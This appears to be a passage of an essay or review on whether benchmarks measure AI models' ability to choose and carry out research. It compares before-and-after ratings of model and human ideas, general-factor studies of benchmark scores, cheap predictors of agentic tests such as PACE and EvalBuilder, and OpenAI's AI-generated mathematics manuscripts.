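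| Average score (1–10) | Model's ideas, before | Model's ideas, after | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

Scores for the model's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on all four measures. The human ideas ended with higher scores, but the difference was not statistically significant when each project counted once. The study therefore shows that the model's advantage disappeared, but not that its ideas were worse.

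Before the experiments were run, reviewers often assumed that a method would work. One wrote that an idea would be exciting enough to publish if the experiments showed significant improvements. Afterwards, reviewers could see whether the method had worked, and they also noticed missing comparisons and heavy computing requirements.

Some of the model's plans were also impractical. It often proposed recruiting experts or native speakers to rate large numbers of outputs, which impressed reviewers when they read the proposals. In six cases, the researchers who carried out the projects replaced these ratings with automatic ones to save time and money, a change that none of the human ideas needed. But leaving out the six projects did not alter the conclusions, so impractical plans explain only a small part of the drop.

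Claude 3.5 Sonnet is much weaker than the models in *rTaste*, and all the ideas were about prompting language models, so the size of the drop may not carry over to newer models or other subjects. The problem with early ratings is probably more general, because scores before and after execution were only weakly correlated in most cases. That is a reason for caution about the reviews in *IdeaTaste*, the preferences in *TASTE* and the scores in *AgentIdeaBench*, which all concern proposals that nobody had carried out. Kanke's auditors did see results, but only from experiments of 45 minutes or less.

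### What laboratories let agents decide

The companies that use models most may offer little evidence about the models' taste in what to study. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, assessed the risks from agents inside four frontier AI laboratories in February and March 2026. According to Kanke, METR found no evidence that any of the four relied on agents to set research agendas or make budget decisions.

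This finding covers only what the laboratories had delegated, and agents may be capable of more. A laboratory might keep these decisions because its agents choose badly. It might also want a person to be accountable for expensive commitments, or have more good ideas than computers to test them on. Or it might have no way to tell whether an agent's choices are good, in which case even an agent that chose well would not be setting the agenda. The assessment also predates the October tests of newer models in *rTaste* by about seven months.

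Handing work to a model would not prove that it can choose well what to study either. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) describes how the company is speeding up its work by handing a growing share of AI development to AI systems. An agent can take over a large share of the coding and experiments while people still decide what the experiments are for. A company may also let an agent choose what to study when mistakes do little harm and are easy to reverse.

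Kanke proposes a study in which an agent's choices would have consequences. The agent would divide a fixed research budget among its own experiments and could change its plans after the first results. Human researchers would receive the same budget, providing the comparison that *rTaste* lacks. Someone would still have to run the experiments that the agents and the researchers turned down, to find out whether either group had missed something better.

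## Do fixed-question scores predict investigative ability anyway?

It would be expensive to give agents a research budget and then carry out the work they turned down. Fixed questions would be a good substitute if the models that answer them well also investigate well, even if the questions don't resemble an investigation. A doctor can estimate a patient's stroke risk from a blood-pressure reading, although high blood pressure is nothing like a stroke.

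A benchmark that sets p to 1 can still rank models correctly if models with a high r also tend to have a high p. This is the best defence of fixed questions because it accepts most of the criticism.

### Cost and repeatability

*PACE* (Song, Sutawika and colleagues, 2026) lists what it costs to run Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 23 benchmarks. A task from SWE-bench Verified, in which an agent repairs real software, costs $1.19, so the full set of 500 costs about $600. A question from GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, costs less than a cent. Open investigations cost more to run, and also more to mark, because somebody has to build a checklist, carry out the proposed experiments or get experts to agree.

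Anyone with the same questions and marking program can also repeat a fixed-question test, and the reference answer settles most disputes about a reply. However, *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) cites earlier work in which scores differed by 1 to 3 points between runs with identical prompts, and changing the software that ran the test could move a score by more than 5 points. Small gaps between leading models' scores are therefore weak evidence that one model is better, even at answering the test questions.

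### The general factor

In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and proposed a single general ability to explain it. Language models' benchmark scores follow the same pattern. To measure how strong the pattern is, researchers find the weighted sum of scores that accounts for the most variation between models. If that sum accounts for most of the variation, it roughly predicts how a model will do on any of the benchmarks.

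In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the research group Epoch AI reports that one component captured about half the variation in its benchmark data. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI calculated a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that a single factor explains 75% of the variation among 156 models on 10 benchmarks.

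*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) provides the most relevant evidence, because four of its 12 benchmarks test professional or agentic work. Across the 96 configurations with complete scores, each a model at one reasoning setting, the first component accounted for 79% of the variation. The four work tests did not form a factor of their own, and they correlated with the academic tests almost as strongly as with one another. This supports the defence, since models that do well on short questions also seem to do well on long tasks.

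Two of Zhu's other results weaken the case for a single general factor. First, release date explains about half of the variation in that factor. Newer models are better at almost everything, so scores on any two tests will correlate to some extent if both old and new models are included. When Zhu adjusted for release date, the factor explained 59.6% of the variation shared across tests, down from 74.5%. Second, three factors predicted scores on a left-out benchmark better than one did, although the advantage was modest and depended on the prediction method.

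Epoch AI found a second component, separate from the general factor, that favours agentic tasks and counts against vision and advanced mathematics. It is called "Claudiness" because Claude models score highest on it. Zeng and Papailiopoulos also found a second factor, but theirs groups agentic search with competition mathematics, opposite coding and long documents. The second factor seems to depend on which tests and models the researchers include, so neither version is a ready-made measure of investigative ability.

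The general factor may also be weakening. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) found that its share fell from 92% among models from 2023 and early 2024 to 64% among those released since September 2024. But the later group contained only four models, too few to establish a trend.

Whether the factor extends to investigation depends on why it exists. Epoch AI contrasts two explanations that would produce much the same benchmark scores. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and developers improve them all at once because customers want them all.

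In the deep world, a model that gets better at answering also gets better at investigating. In the contingent world, investigative agency improves only if developers work on it, and they have less reason to do so if their benchmarks don't measure it. Ye and colleagues trained a small model only to complete tasks, and it explored less afterward, which suggests that p and r can move in opposite directions.

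### How a high correlation can hide the leaders' order

Suppose a fixed-question test ranks ten models from first to tenth. An open investigation ranks the bottom six in the same order but reverses the top four. The usual rank correlation, Spearman's ρ, is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where d is the difference between a model's two ranks and n is the number of models. The top four have differences of 3, 1, 1 and 3, so Σd² is 20 and ρ is 1 − 120/990, or 0.88. Among the top four alone, ρ is −1. If the testers add ten weaker models that both tests rank in the same order, ρ rises to 0.98, but the leaders are still in reverse order.

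This happens with real benchmarks too. Epoch AI points out that METR's time-horizon test, which measures the length of tasks a model can complete, has results for models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025. Models that far apart will rank similarly on almost any test. According to Epoch AI, this helps explain some high correlations on benchmarks where current models do differ.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos's results show that models with similar scores are much harder to rank from their results on other benchmarks. They collected public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks and built a method that predicts missing scores from known ones. With half of a model's scores hidden, the method put 83.8% of pairs of models in the right order on a given benchmark, and 92.1% of pairs whose true scores were at least five points apart. These figures imply an accuracy of about 56% for closer pairs,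 little better than chance, though the estimate is rough because the published figures are medians across benchmarks. Someone choosing between the best current models will often be comparing a close pair.

### Predicting agents from cheap questions

Other researchers have tried to predict performance on agentic tests directly. *APTBench* (Qin, Xi and colleagues, 2025) is designed to estimate, before a model's training is finished, how good an agent it will become. At that stage it is a base model, which can continue a text but struggles to follow instructions or work through a long task. *APTBench* therefore uses multiple-choice and completion questions made from records of successful agent runs. In one type, the model sees the task and the first few steps, then chooses the best plan for the next step. The wrong options may include ending the task too early or repeating a search that has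 already succeeded, so some questions partly test whether the model can judge when to stop.

General tests predicted agentic performance poorly. Six models scored almost the same on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, but their fully trained versions differed by about 30 points on SWE-bench Verified. Most of the correlations between general and agentic tests were negative. The sample was small and covered only recent models, for which one would expect the general factor to be least useful. APTBench scores, by contrast, correlated strongly and positively with SWE-bench Verified scores.

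APTBench also has questions made from research runs, such as choosing the best plan for a report. But Qin and colleagues found no widely adopted benchmark for research agents, so they checked these questions against SWE-bench Verified too. They therefore showed that the questions help to predict software repair, but didn't test whether they predict research ability. Choosing a good plan from a list is also easier than thinking of one, just as GPT-5.5 could recognise an informative medical fact more easily than ask for it.

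Song and colleagues' method, PACE, works with fully trained models. It selects the 100 items from 19 inexpensive benchmarks that best track performance on an agentic test across 13 models. It then uses a fourteenth model's answers to those items to predict its score on the agentic test. The researchers repeated this with each model left out in turn.

In *EvalBuilder*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead had AI agents write the cheap test. Each agent had 16 hours to write about 50 tasks that would rank models in the same order as an expensive benchmark. The agent could see seven models' scores and trajectories on that benchmark, and the researchers held out three other models for the final check.

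The table shows how well the predictions matched the real rankings. For EvalBuilder, each column gives the best result among the five agents' tests.

| Method | Models | Test it predicts | Rank correlation | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACE | 14 | SWE-bench Multimodal (software repair with images) | 0.89 | 85% |
| PACE | 14 | SWT-Bench (writing tests for software bugs) | 0.89 | 90% |
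| PACE | 14 | GAIA (questions that require browsing and tools) | 0.79 | 83% |
| PACE | 14 | SWE-bench Verified | 0.67 | 79% |
| EvalBuilder | 10 | SWE-bench Verified | 0.59 | 62% |
| EvalBuilder | 10 | Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 0.47 | 69% |

PACE is good evidence that items can predict a benchmark's scores without resembling the benchmark. SWE-bench Verified contains only text, but 65 of the 100 items that PACE selected to predict it test image understanding. Song and colleagues suggest that these items separate leading models especially well. But this link may not hold when developers train their models differently, and the researchers warn that errors may grow for models unlike the 14 they used. The prediction for SWE-bench Verified is also fragile, since its correlation fell from 0.67 to 0.39 without a step that allows for noise in the target scores.

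EvalBuilder's results are much weaker. With only ten models, even its best correlation is not statistically significant. The ten tests that the agents built put an average of 53% of model pairs in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing. One test by DeepSeek-V4-Pro correctly ordered 70% of the pairs of models its builder had seen, but only 14% of the pairs that included a new model. Selecting from thousands of existing questions may work better than writing 50 new ones, and EvalBuilder's models may also have been closer in ability.

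Each of the predicted tests gives the agent a bug to fix, a command-line task or a question to answer, so the agent never chooses its own question. These studies therefore show that questions that take few resources to run can sometimes predict r on tasks that take many. They don't show whether such questions predict p.

### When the shortcuts are gone

Some rankings do change when researchers remove the question or the chance to answer from memory. DeepSeek v3.2 rose from last place to sixth on *LiveBrowseComp*'s recent questions. On DDR-Bench, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was well ahead of models that match it on most other benchmarks. In *rTaste*, four models proposed similar numbers of good experiments, but two made most of the less obvious proposals.

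These changes are modest. The rank correlation between BrowseComp and *LiveBrowseComp* was 0.74, about the same as the median Epoch AI found between pairs of ordinary benchmarks. Removing the memory shortcut therefore changed the models' ranking no more than switching to another fixed-question test often does. DDR-Bench and *rTaste* also differ from ordinary benchmarks in their scaffolds, subjects and marking, any of which could affect the ranking.

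A large gap in general capability probably predicts a gap in investigative ability, because r limits what a model can find on its own. The case is much weaker for the leading models, because their fixed-question scores are close together and the factor studies contain no test of choosing what to investigate. Epoch AI suggests finding an unusual benchmark that models haven't trained on and checking whether it correlates with general capability. A test of open investigation would be a good candidate.

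### Four thousand mathematical problems

Mathematics is the hardest case for the distinction between answering and investigating. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems and sorted the manuscripts into 372 groups of related results. Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) says that most of the problems came with a single prompt. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that most results took an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking compute.

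These results show that answering a posed question can be research of the highest level. The model could not have remembered the answers, because nobody had found them before. Marking did not require a reference answer either, since mathematicians or software can check a new proof step by step. For OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, an earlier set of results from August 2026, the model put each of its arguments into a form that the proof checker Lean could verify. The tokens needed to find all ten solutions would have cost about $2,000.

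A hard problem also leaves many decisions to the model, including which special cases to examine, which intermediate results to prove and when to abandon an approach. These are decisions about what to look into, so the results are evidence that models can investigate within a question. They count against the view that models can only carry out steps someone else has planned.

But the model did not have to decide which problems were worth working on. OpenAI describes the ten problems from August as being "of substantial interest to their respective mathematical communities", so mathematicians had already judged them worth solving. A problem also defines success, and the solver can stop once the proof is complete.

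The model also never had to choose among the problems, because it tried all 4,000. We can't tell from the published results whether it would have picked the ones it could solve if it had been limited to 400, or done no better than a random selection. Even if it had picked only problems it could solve, that would show only that it could recognize them, not that it could tell which solutions would matter most to mathematicians.

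Where people have already compiled a list of problems and correct answers are easy to recognise, choosing among the problems arguably matters less as each attempt takes less computing. If three hours of computing can settle a problem, a company can try every problem on the list and keep the answers that pass a check. A hospital record comes with no such list. Even if a model wrote 400 questions about one patient and answered them all correctly, it would still have to choose which three answers the doctor should read first.
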